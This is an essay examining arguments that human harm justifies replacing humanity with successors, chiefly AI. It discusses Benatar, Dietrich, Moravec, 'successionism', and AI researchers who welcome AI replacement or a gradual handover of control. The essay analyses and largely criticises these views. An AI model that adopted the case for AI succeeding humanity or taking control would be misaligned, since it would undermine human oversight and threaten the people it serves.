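# Arguments from human harm to replacing humanity with better successors

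## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

Some philosophers and technologists argue that other beings should take humanity's place because humans do so much harm. A *successor*, in this debate, is a being, artificial or biological, that would take over from humanity as the main intelligent inhabitant of the world. *Replacement* means that humans cease to exist, or nearly so, while successors take over their place and resources. Most people who have defended replacement since 2001 have had artificial successors in mind, though the argument would work just as well for biological ones. It has five premises:

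1. **Harm.** Humans cause vast suffering, death and destruction.
2. **Fixity.** This harm comes from human nature, and no reform will remove it.
3. **Feasibility.** It is possible to make beings that have human merits and lack human defects.
4. **Comparison.** A world of such beings would be better than a world with humans in it.
5. **Action.** People have reason to bring about the better world when the cost to them is small.

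Therefore humans should give way to these successors.

Each step has able defenders, and later sections test them one by one. The premises play different roles in the argument. Someone who accepts the harm step but thinks people can change has a reason to prevent wars and close slaughterhouses, but not yet a reason to replace humanity. Someone who accepts harm and fixity but doubts that anyone can make better beings might conclude that humanity should end, but would have little reason to think anything should replace it. The comparison step doesn't depend on harm or fixity. A defender can grant that humans are perfectly decent and still think successors would be so much happier or wiser that their world would be better.

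### Well-being, "better" and "ought"

*Well-being* is how good a life is for the one who lives it. A saint in constant pain may live admirably but have very little well-being, while a contented swindler may have plenty. So "beings without human defects" could mean beings that behave better than humans or beings that have greater well-being, and a being might do one without the other.

Suppose that the next century will hold either ten billion humans, each with a life worth 60 on a scale of well-being, or ten billion successors, each with a life worth 90. Nobody would exist in both cases. On the *total view*, which ranks worlds by adding up everyone's well-being, the successors' world is better, with a total of 900 billion against 600 billion. This is a judgment of *impersonal betterness*, meaning that one world can be better than another even if it is better for no one who exists in both.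 The number of lives matters a great deal on this view. Writers sympathetic to it have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. The eight billion humans now alive are less than one part in 10^48 of that number.

People who hold a *person-affecting view* reject this comparison. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humans keep having children and nobody ever builds the successors, the successors lose nothing, because they never exist. The human century is then no worse than the other one, and the comparison step fails. But this is a weak defense of humanity, because if successors replaced us, the future humans who never existed would lose nothing either. That leaves only the effects on the people and animals already here to consider.

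Whether an outcome is better is a separate question from whether anyone ought to bring it about. A surgeon who secretly kills one patient and uses the organs to save five brings about an outcome with four more survivors, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon ought not to do it. The comparison step is about which world is better, while the conclusion is about what should happen. Only the action step connects them, and it is worded modestly, since a person can have *a* reason to do something and much stronger reasons against it.

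### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is a process, and being extinct is the state that follows it. Dying and being dead differ in the same way, and a person can dread one without the other. Some philosophers think only the process of human extinction can be bad, so they see nothing to regret if nobody suffers or dies early. Others count the state as a loss in its own right. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, thought the step from 99 percent of humanity dying to everyone dying was far worse than the step from peace to 99 percent dying, because only total extinction eliminates humanity's whole future. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

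*Pro-extinctionism* is the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. The view is about the outcome, so someone can hold it and still be horrified by every quick way of reaching it. Its best-known proponent is the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist. Adam Kirsch, in The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, quotes Benatar taking comfort in the thought that one day there will be no people. But Benatar accepts extinction only through people ceasing to have children, not through killing.

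How humanity is replaced matters because the argument's action step applies only when the sacrifice is small. An AI that killed eight billion people would clearly fail that condition, however good the AI was. A gradual replacement over a century or so, in which people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, might meet it. A fair test of the argument should therefore assume that replacement is gradual and voluntary.

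### Ending, replacement and loss of control

People in this debate easily confuse three conclusions that need separate support: that humanity should end, that successors should replace humanity, and that humans should lose control.

People can want humanity to end without wanting a successor. Kirsch describes two camps that welcome a world without humans but otherwise have almost nothing in common. Members of the first, which Kirsch calls Anthropocene anti-humanism after the present era of human domination of the planet, are revolted by the destruction of nature and do not need anyone to inherit the Earth. The second camp, transhumanists, want technology to carry intelligent life beyond its human form. They can also contemplate humanity's disappearance calmly, but they fear it might come before anyone has built a successor. *Intellectual History of Anti-Humanity Thought*, from Extinction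 Bounties, a project that aims to avert catastrophic risks from new technology, makes the same distinction. Someone who thinks that AI would have far more good experience than humans ever could is arguing for a better universe, and need not want humanity gone for its own sake.

Humans could be replaced in two ways. They could build new beings from scratch, or they could alter themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers, until their descendants were no longer human. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists have focused on newly built AI and overlooked how many people in Silicon Valley would like to become the successors themselves. An online essay, *why i am not a successionist*, illustrates why the difference might matter. Humans evolved from chimps, more or less, but it would have been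 a different kind of event if the chimps had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had grown clever and good, peacefully sterilized the chimps and taken over the planet.

Making successors does not by itself amount to replacement, since humans might live on beside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it is hopeless, because humans would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources that the superiors could put to other purposes. That may be a fair prediction about powerful posthumans in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from human harm. Pushing a weaker species aside because it takes up room is among the worst human crimes. Beings without human defects presumably would not do it, so the better the successors are, the less obvious it is why humans would have to disappear.

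Loss of control is different again, because humans can lose control and go on living. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only its author's views, Dean Ball describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human could. People who insist on taking part only slow the business down, so owners and managers hand over control, and competition spreads the practice through the whole economy. Ball leaves open what happens next. Machines that held humans in high regard might make everyone rich, or people might have less and less influence over what went on around them. Ball claims that many people in the technology industry quietly expect human primacy to end in some way like this.

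In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone building AI at a large lab who saw no future for humanity except permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. This person did not want that outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Such resignation does not depend on humans being wicked or on machines being better than humans. Someone could share it and still think the comparison step plainly false.

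### From Butler's machines to "successionism"

The idea of a morally superior machine is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin. Butler, writing as Cellarius, asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He predicted that machines would in time surpass humans in power and even in self-control. "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice, no impure desires" would trouble them, and they would be free of sin, shame and sorrow.

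Butler predicted that humans would not go extinct but would stand to machines as dogs and horses stand to humans. They would probably live better in captivity than in their present wild state, because the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction. Butler claimed as evidence that people treat their cattle and sheep with great kindness. Later in the letter, however, Butler calls for war to the death and the destruction of every machine by "the well-wisher of his species". The first well-known portrait of successors without human vices therefore comes with the opposite of the modern conclusion. It is unclear how seriously to take any of this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators cannot agree on whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticize it. Two years later Butler described machines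 as extensions of the human body, and the novel *Erewhon* (1872) presents them as something closer to parasites.

Butler praises the machines almost entirely for what they lack, but an object with no experiences, such as a kettle, also lacks jealousy. In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), George Eliot's narrator imagines machines that drive humans to extinction and carry on all the outward business of a civilization, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If the successors have no vices because they have no experiences, then they have no well-being either, and adding more of them does not increase total well-being.

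The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was the modern advocate of Butler's idea. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that human culture already passes between generations outside the genes, in libraries and computers, but still depends on human bodies to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture will no longer need those bodies. Moravec pictured a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and did not mean this as a warning.

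Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, added a timetable: four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, from reptile-level machines in the 2000s to human-level reasoning in the 2030s. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. At first people would benefit greatly. Taxes on robot industries would fund a pension for everyone, the retirement age would fall toward birth, and human voters would keep the robots under control. In space, beyond human law, robot companies and former humans would redesign themselves and compete, and those that fell behind would probably become raw material for their neighbors. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before joining in.

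Moravec's machines are less serene than Butler's. He expected most of them to be decent, since a good reputation matters a lot to beings who live forever, but thought that Darwinian selection would still determine the outcome. His case for them relies more on kinship than on moral superiority. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) calls intelligent machines "children of our minds", and parents usually hope that their children will outdo them. The comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, because ordinary parents die whether or not their children flourish, whereas Moravec's mind children could take the place of human children.

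*Superhumanism*, a magazine profile by Charles Platt, reports that Moravec saw the extinction of humanity in its present form as the best thing anyone could hope for. It also reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose, in a long essay, twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific".

Moravec was mostly predicting humanity's replacement and welcoming it. In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich made a moral argument, based mainly on human vice, for building machines to take over. In 2017 another philosopher, Derek Shiller, argued for artificial replacement on the basis of future generations' welfare. The word *successionism* came later, and writers on the subject credit it to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It means the view that AI should, or may well, succeed humanity as the bearer of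 value or the holder of power. This definition puts people who want replacement under the same label as people who merely expect humanity to lose control.

### Who holds the view now

Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes an invitation-only symposium that Samuel attended at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized it to discuss the "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, protested that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

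Faggella's own case went roughly as follows. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it for now, but may not be its best carrier. If AI could carry it much further and have kinds of experience that humans cannot imagine, people should let it. This argument uses only the comparison step and does not depend on human cruelty, so pointing to human kindness does not answer it.

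One guest, a biologist, wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then to direct its own evolution, and accepted that only some humans would survive. Another, a researcher from a major AI company, did not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A well-stocked library would preserve the human spirit in that sense too, so this is a very weak form of survival.

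Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list supports a slightly weaker claim, that some influential people are interested enough in the idea to spend an evening on it. A symposium on worthy successors will attract people who like the idea, and Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so it is hard to tell how many of the other guests speak for anyone but themselves. *why i am not a successionist* makes a larger claim, that a large fraction of the people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI, but offers it as an impression.

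Famous technologists' remarks about replacing humanity are hard to interpret. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. By October 2026, Musk was posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many people read this as a wish to see machines replace humans. That reading may be right, but Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards.

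The open dispute at the AI companies is over control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know how unwelcome a handover would be and have no better plan. Thezvi considers every alternative at least as doomed as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

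## What human harm shows on its own

The best-developed argument from human harm doesn't mention successors. It comes from David Benatar, who would welcome an end to humanity through childlessness. He is an *anti-natalist*, meaning someone who thinks it is usually or always wrong to have children. His better-known reason for this view is that every child will suffer during their life. *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (Benatar, 2015) gives a different reason, which is that the child will hurt others. This second argument could be sound even if every human life were good for the person living it.

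### Benatar's misanthropic argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a species does enormous harm, by hurting and killing on a huge scale, and will probably go on doing it, people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of that species.
2. Humans do harm on that scale.

Therefore people have a presumptive duty not to bring new humans into existence.

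The duty doesn't require anyone to kill, or to stop others from having children. It applies even if some members of the species are not dangerous, as long as a new member is likely enough to do serious harm. Benatar supports the premise by imagining that some people bred a new kind of animal as destructive to humans and other animals as humans are. Almost everyone would condemn the breeders, and Benatar sees no reason to judge parents less harshly.

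If the animals in the example were a fair copy of humanity, they would also nurse the sick, write symphonies and worry about whether they ought to exist, but most readers will picture something like a pack of vicious dogs. A fair copy of humanity would in effect be people, and it is not obvious that everyone would condemn whoever made them.

The premises also leave a small gap, because the first covers species that will probably go on causing harm, while the second covers only what humans do now. Benatar fills this gap with evidence that the harm comes from a dark side of human nature. Eric Dietrich's case for building beings without human vices depends even more on how far that nature can change.

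Most of Benatar's evidence supports the second premise. By his count, humans have murdered many hundreds of millions of people in mass killings, and Genghis Khan was responsible for the deaths of 11.1 percent of everyone then alive. Twentieth-century genocides included those of the Herero, the Armenians, the Jews, the Roma and the Tutsi. People also rape, torture and enslave one another, and in everyday life they lie, cheat and break promises. They follow the crowd and obey authority even when this leads them to hurt someone. Many of history's worst rulers stayed in power until they died of natural causes, or retired in peace. Benatar argues that humanity's great achievements don't excuse the species, because most humans could never have managed them.

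The largest numbers concern animals. Benatar reports that people slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill about 103.6 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses. He adds 5 billion sea animals caught by accident and at least 115 million animals used in experiments. These figures exclude the hundreds of millions of male chicks killed because they will never lay eggs.

The number of land animals killed each year has grown since then. *If Humans Were Killed at the Same Rate as Animals for Food*, from the newsletter Vegan Horizon, adds up the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's figures for 2023 and gets about 85.4 billion, including 76.2 billion chickens. That is about ten and a half animals for every person on Earth, compared with about nine on Benatar's figure. His aquatic total was probably far too low from the start. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024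 that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019.

Benatar's environmental evidence is partly out of date. He cites pollution, melting icecaps, the destruction of the rain forests and rising seas that threaten Nauru, Tuvalu and the Maldives. These problems remain. He also cites the thinning of the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and UN scientists now expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this part of the case describes population growth as exponential, but the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s, and the UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s.

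The second premise is plainly true. The slaughter figures alone show that humans cause a vast amount of death, and it is hard to believe that most of the animals live pleasantly before they are killed. The weak step in the argument is the one from this premise to the conclusion.

### Counting the good as well as the harm

A *presumptive* duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to act otherwise. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch has a presumptive duty to turn up, but the need to save a child drowning on the way would defeat it. Benatar thinks the duty not to create humans is "very rarely if ever defeated".

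Benatar argues that the good a new person does would have to be much greater than the harm they do, counting harm to animals and the environment as well as to other people. Saving two lives, for example, would not make up for committing a violent murder, and he thinks the number saved would have to be much higher. He doesn't count good done to future generations, because they would not exist if people obeyed the duty not to have children. An exceptional child might still do enough good, but parents can't know that theirs will.

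The first premise is about *gross* harm, meaning harm before subtracting the good. Gross harm alone is a strange test. Surgeons as a group cause a great deal of pain and quite a few deaths, yet nobody thinks there is even a presumptive duty not to train more of them. One could insist that there is such a duty and that the benefits of surgery always defeat it, but then the conclusion depends on the *net* effect, the good minus the harm.

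Benatar could reasonably reply that surgeons hurt people who agree to it and who benefit themselves, whereas a chicken gets nothing out of human music. Most people think it wrong to hurt one individual badly so that others can enjoy themselves, even if the total benefit exceeds the harm. This supports an objection to what people do to chickens, but parents are one step removed from that harm, just as a mother whose son commits murder has not committed murder herself. Benatar could answer that a child's eating meat is hardly a remote risk, since the parents will usually be the ones buying it for the first eighteen years.

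His rule about future generations is weaker. If everyone stopped having children, there would be no future people to help, but also none to rob or murder, and no future broiler chickens to harm. A consistent rule would exclude the harms as well as the benefits. And if only one couple stops, the next generation will still exist, so the good their child might have done for it should count.

Benatar needs something like the asymmetry behind his better-known argument to count the future harm but not the future good. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. This fits a common conviction that people have a strong duty not to create a child who would live in agony but no duty to create a happy one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David DeGrazia thinks this conviction may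 just reflect that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit. Thaddeus Metz prefers a symmetrical view on which absent pain is merely not bad and absent pleasure merely not good. The dispute is still open, but it makes the misanthropic argument less independent of Benatar's better-known one than it looked, because evidence of harm, such as slaughterhouses, isn't enough to justify excluding the good in future lives.

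Todd May, another philosopher, weighs the good humanity does against the harm in a 2018 New York Times essay, which Gulf News also ran under the title *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*. He tentatively concludes that extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to tragic characters like Oedipus and King Lear, who do serious wrong but still have the audience's sympathy. Humanity devastates the lives of animals through climate change, the spread of human settlement and factory farming, but it also brings art, science and a kind of wonder at the world that few if any other animals can feel.

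May then says that saving the works of Shakespeare wouldn't be worth sacrificing even one innocent human life. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, hardly anyone would save the paintings before the visitors. So unless there is a profound moral gap between humans and other animals, he argues, culture can't justify the amount of suffering that people inflict on animals.

This is a good argument against killing for the sake of culture, but it leaves out most of what is good about humanity. May counts only things like Shakespeare's plays and the sciences. If one human life is worth more than all of Shakespeare, then billions of future lives are worth far more than the plays. Most of what makes a human life good is more ordinary, like friends, work, children and good food. May might say that people who never exist don't miss any of this. That may be true, but the reply relies on the disputed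 asymmetry.

### What one more person adds

Benatar's premises are about a species, while the decision to have a child is about one person. Nicholas Smyth, in *What Is the Question to which Anti-Natalism Is the Answer?*, thinks that Benatar blurs the two. Smyth notes that human violence against humans has declined rapidly for centuries. Benatar responds that the population has exploded, so total violence still matters even if each person commits less. Smyth doesn't see why a couple deciding whether to have a child should care about this total, since knowing that human procreation in general leads to a lot of suffering doesn't answer their question.

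Smyth, in *Nothing Personal*, adds that one child's contribution to the pool of suffering is insignificant. He also lists parents' actual reasons for having children, such as the bonds that a difficult pregnancy and birth can create, and complains that philosophers of procreation rarely discuss them. He is right that these reasons exist and that Benatar owes parents an explanation of why aggregate suffering should outweigh them. But a tiny share of a huge total can still be a lot of harm. A man who kills one person can't defend himself by saying that he added almost nothing to the world's sixty million or so deaths a year. For individuals, Benatar estimates that an average meat eater will consume at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

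By rough arithmetic, the case against having a particular child rests mostly on harm to animals, chiefly chickens, even though killers such as Genghis Khan feature prominently in the case against humanity. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021. If that rate held for a whole lifetime, roughly one person in 240 would die by homicide, so an average additional person would be responsible for about 0.004 homicides. At the 2023 rate of slaughter, that person would also account for the deaths of about 770 land animals over 73 years. Including wars and genocides would raise the number of human deaths, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

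It is hard to judge how bad the harm to 770 animals is. Roughly 690 of them would be chickens, and a chicken on an industrial meat farm lives six or seven weeks, so their lives would add up to eighty or ninety years. That means a typical person has about one meat chicken being raised for them at any given time, usually in miserable conditions. There are also laying hens, pigs and an uncertain number of fish. Someone who thinks each death is a grave wrong will still find 770 deaths appalling. Someone who cares mainly about suffering has to ask whether a reasonably happy human life can outweigh the misery of a chicken or two and some fish over the same years. Reasonable people will disagree, but it isn't obvious that it can't.

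People also differ widely from the average. A child in a vegetarian family in India will probably eat far fewer animals than a child in Texas, and emissions per person vary just as widely. Benatar could reply that parents can't control what their children grow up to eat. That is true, but parents know where they live, how much money they have and what their family eats. These facts predict one child's effects much better than the record of the whole species, which includes events as remote as the Mongol conquests. If the duty depends on expected harm, it should be much stronger for some couples than for others, and for some it might disappear.

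A defender might argue that the duty falls on everyone together instead of on each couple. *Axiological pessimism procreation and collective responsibility* (2025) argues for a collective duty to end human procreation, on the view that human existence is bad overall for humans because of a form of evil it causes. The duty holds only if ending procreation would not produce more of the same evil. This answers a parent who asks what difference one child makes, since people can have duties together that none of them could carry out alone. But it doesn't tell the parent what to do if nearly everyone else will go on having children.

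### Whether humanity has lost its claim to continue

Some writers find human history so bad that humanity no longer deserves a future, or at least has no special claim to one. In *An Argument for the Global Suicide of Humanity*, Kochi and Ordan (2008) start from the physicist Stephen Hawking's suggestion that people will have to colonize other planets to survive. They reply that colonists would take humanity's destructiveness with them. Scientists who experiment on animals assume that they may sacrifice less valuable beings for a greater good. Kochi and Ordan apply that reasoning without assuming that humans are worth more, and conclude that humanity would be the best species to sacrifice for the good of all the others.

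Kochi and Ordan's proposal is less violent than their paper's title suggests. It would require everyone's agreement, and the least violent method would be for people to stop having children. Kochi and Ordan don't expect this to happen and call the proposal a thought experiment.

Kochi and Ordan doubt that reform would be enough, because everyone who takes part in modern life shares in the damage. An activist who gives up meat still uses electricity, rides the bus and pays taxes. The only way to opt out completely is for there to be no more humans. This is true, but it shows only that everyone does some harm. An activist who takes a polluting bus to a meeting that gets a battery farm closed has still helped the animals, who would be worse off if the activist had never been born. Kochi and Ordan also leave open the possibility that a revolutionary change in how people treat other species could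 redeem humanity.

They also argue that the Holocaust, commonly seen as an aberration, looks closer to the norm when compared with the destruction of indigenous peoples across the world. In their view, humanity has forfeited any special place it may once have had.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Robert Nozick, an American philosopher best known for defending a minimal state, compares the Holocaust to the Fall in Christian teaching, as an event that changed the standing of the whole species. He thinks that before the Holocaust, the end of humanity would have been a further tragedy on top of the deaths of the people involved. It no longer would be, in his view, because humanity has lost its claim to continue. Nozick does not think that people deserve to be destroyed, and he still regards each of their deaths as a tragedy. His view is nearly the reverse of May's, since May thinks extinction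 would be tragic and perhaps good, whereas Nozick denies that it would be a further tragedy but never calls it good.

This is hard to turn into an argument, though its force is easy to feel. Guilt belongs to the people who did something, and a child born next year had no part in the Holocaust. Humanity also includes the victims, and it would be very odd if the murder of six million Jews had taken away the survivors' claim to have descendants. A verdict on the past also prevents no harm, whereas following Benatar's duty would. And even if humanity has no special claim to continue, that doesn't give anyone a reason to end it, just as a tenant with no right to renew a lease may still be the best person to have in the house.

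### Animals in a world without humans

If the point is to spare animals, it matters what their lives would be like without people. Most farm animals would not exist, since farmers breed them to be eaten. Some philosophers think this counts in favor of eating meat, because the animals get a life they would otherwise never have had. That may be a fair point about sheep on a hillside in New Zealand, but not about most of the 76 billion chickens, whose lives are probably worse than never having lived.

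Wild animals are harder to judge. May concedes that nature is not peaceful, but says that no other creature's predatory behavior is remotely as deep or widespread as humanity's. In a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, Benatar grants that many other species cause a lot of suffering, but he calls humans the most destructive of all and thinks the amount of suffering could fall radically without them. Both are comparing humans with other species. Judging whether the world would be better without humans requires comparing the whole world with and without them, including whatever would live where the cities and fields are now.

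A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but in a stable population only a couple of her young will survive to replace her and her mate. Most of the others starve or get eaten very early. Nobody knows how much such small creatures feel, or whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. If they contain more suffering, people have prevented a lot of it by destroying habitat, and there would be more of it on an Earth without humans. If wild lives are mostly good, destroying habitat is even worse than it looks, and Benatar's case gets stronger. Humans are also the only animals that could deliberately make life in the wild less harsh. European governments have used baits to vaccinate wild foxes against rabies, though mainly to protect people and their pets.

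Defenders have two good replies. One is that the misery on factory farms is well documented, while the balance of suffering in the wild is guesswork, and a guess is a poor reason to keep the farms running. But closing the farms would also end that misery, without human extinction. The other reply is that people, unlike wolves, can know better, so they have a duty not to cause harm whatever wolves do. This reply doesn't require working out whether the world would contain less suffering without humans. It protects Benatar's conclusion about parents, but it gives up the claim that a world without humans would be better, and an argument for replacement needs a claim of that kind.

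The last humans might also behave worse than their grandparents. Leak (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and (The Right Kinds of) Environmental Attitudes*, cites a survey of 13,632 American adults in which the most popular reason for protecting the environment was to preserve it for future generations. Leak argues that most people would probably lose interest in recycling and greener diets if they knew there would be no future generations. The last humans would also grow old with failing infrastructure and no younger workers to look after them. These harms are real, but they would last for about one lifetime, and Benatar could reply that people might otherwise go on slaughtering animals for thousands of years.

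### From fewer children to a successor

If Benatar can meet all these objections, he has shown that people should have no children, or very few. In the passage on Quotewise, he suggests that people who don't accept that there should be no more humans could still use the argument to defend a less extreme conclusion. The duty falls on would-be parents, who, as Leak notes, should not force it on anyone else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benatar does not want the law to require contraception or abortion.

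None of this is yet a reason to create a successor. An empty planet would meet Benatar's demand as well as one full of benevolent machines. His first premise covers any species, so people who want to build successors would have to show that the new beings won't cause vast harm. Someone might want successors to care for wild animals, but that wouldn't be a reason for humans to leave.

A defender of replacement can't simply add successors to the end of Benatar's argument. The usual reason for creating successors is that they would have wonderful lives, which is a reason only if good future lives count. But then the good lives of billions of future humans count too, and the case against humanity looked as strong as it did partly because Benatar and May gave those lives so little weight.

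## Dietrich's case for building beings without human vices

Benatar wants people to stop having children and has no interest in what might take their place. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University in New York State, wants to build it. He first published his argument in 2001, retold it for general readers in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), and reworked the original paper, *Homo sapiens 2.0*, for a book on machine ethics in 2011. It is the argument from harm to replacement in its purest form, and it goes roughly like this:

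1. Humans are a terrible danger to other life on Earth and to one another.
2. Evolution made them this way, so education will not change them much.
3. Humans have also produced things worth preserving, such as art and science.
4. People could build machines that carry on these good things and do far less harm.

Therefore people should build the machines and then "exit, stage left".

The danger to other life is mostly extinction. Dietrich cites biologists who thought that up to 20 percent of species could disappear within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's estimate that half would be gone in a century if people kept destroying the biosphere at the same rate. Almost two-thirds of the 30 years have passed, and biologists have documented the extinction of nothing close to 20 percent of species, though they have yet to name most species and a great many are in decline. Humans also endanger one another.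 They lie, steal, rape, murder and discriminate, and Dietrich stresses that ordinary people do these things. In the 2011 version, he sets aside Hitler, Pol Pot and the September 11 terrorists as people whom science can't yet explain, so his account of human evil doesn't cover the genocides that take up so much of Benatar's case.

### Why a possible successor matters

People usually defend humanity by saying that its achievements outweigh its crimes, but this only shows that humanity is better than nothing, not that it is better than a replacement. Suppose humans produce 100 units of good a year and 60 of harm. They would be 40 units ahead of an empty planet, but 55 behind machines that could produce the same good with only 5 units of harm. Similarly, doctors will prescribe a drug that cures an infection but damages the kidneys if they have nothing better. Once they have a harmless drug that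 works equally well, they stop prescribing the old one, even though it did more good than harm.

This move is clever, and Benatar's argument has nothing like it. Dietrich grants that art and science "no doubt" used to justify humanity's existence, but thinks they stopped doing so when AI became a real possibility. That is too early, since doctors don't withdraw a drug because someone might one day invent a better one. He also claims that human goodness is "more than balanced" by human depravity. If so, it's hard to see how art and science ever justified humanity. His argument would be better without this claim, because the comparison with machines works even if humans do far more good than harm.

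Dietrich also leaves out the value that a person's life has for that person. He treats humans much like a drug, which is good only for what it does to patients, because he values them as a source of art and science. Once better machines exist, he thinks, our continued existence will be "at best pointless". But a retired plumber may still enjoy his garden even if he is of no further use to anyone.

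Dietrich never explains how humans would disappear. He thinks the machines would be too good to kill anyone. He wants humans gone because they would otherwise go on doing harm, so his case depends heavily on whether they could learn to stop.

### From "evolved" to "unchangeable"

Dietrich thinks that teaching people to behave better either won't work or will take draconian measures. To anyone who disagrees, he says, "Great! Give it a try, what have you got to lose?" Presumably we would lose nothing, which is a good reason to try teaching before extinction. His evidence that teaching will fail is mainly evolutionary explanations of child abuse and rape.

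Dietrich reports that the best predictor of whether someone will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather, citing *Homicide* (1988), by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. He compares stepfathers with langurs, a kind of Asian monkey. When a male langur takes over a troop, he kills the infants his predecessor fathered and then mates with their mothers. Dietrich thinks humans carry the same evolutionary baggage.

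Daly himself rejects the comparison. In *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, Daly and Perry (2022) ask whether evolution designed human stepparents to kill infants as it designed langurs, and answer "Clearly not!" No society treats such killings as routine, and the victim's relatives may take revenge. The killers have often battered the child for weeks or months before the death, which does nothing for their own reproduction. Daly and Perry think the killings are a by-product of a much milder tendency in parents to care more about their own children than about other people's. The average stepparent does invest in a stepchild, though less than a birth parent would.

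Researchers also disagree about the size of the "Cinderella effect", their name for the extra risk to stepchildren. According to Daly and Perry, Canadian stepfathers between 1974 and 1990 beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers living with their children. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, in *Child homicides by stepfathers* (2019), studied killings of young children in England and Wales from 2000 to 2015 and put the figure at about 16 times. Some of the men police had recorded as stepfathers didn't live with the child and may hardly have known them. Stepfathers of small children also tend to be young, and young fathers of both kinds are more dangerous. When Nobes and colleagues looked only at men who lived with the child and adjusted for the men's ages, the figure fell to about six times. They found no extra risk for children over four.

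Daly replied that Nobes and colleagues had misrepresented earlier research (*"Cinderella effects" in lethal child abuse are genuine and large*, 2022). Nobes answered that other differences between families probably explain most or all of the gap (*Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"*, 2023).

Swedish figures partly support Nobes. Temrin (2024), in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, counted 174 children under 15 killed by fathers or stepfathers between 1965 and 2009, 15 of them by stepfathers. Relative to the number of children in each kind of family, stepfathers killed about twice as often as biological fathers who lived with the child's mother. But single biological fathers killed more than five times as often, which a lack of kinship can't explain. Stepfathers and single fathers were more likely than other fathers to have mental health problems and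 convictions for violence or drugs.

Even on Daly's figures, fewer than one in 3,000 of the young children living with a Canadian stepfather died this way in a year. Non-fatal abuse is much more common, but so many stepfathers resist the temptation that the abuse is weak evidence that people can't learn to resist it.

Dietrich's account of rape relies on *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), by the biologist Randy Thornhill and the anthropologist Craig Palmer. In *Why Men Rape*, an article adapted from the book, Thornhill and Palmer (2000) argue that rape is a sexual act with evolutionary origins. They point out that most victims are of childbearing age, that rapists seldom use more force than they need, and that males of many other species force females to mate. Thornhill thinks natural selection favored rape itself, whereas Palmer thinks rape is a side effect of other traits, such as men's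 strong sex drive.

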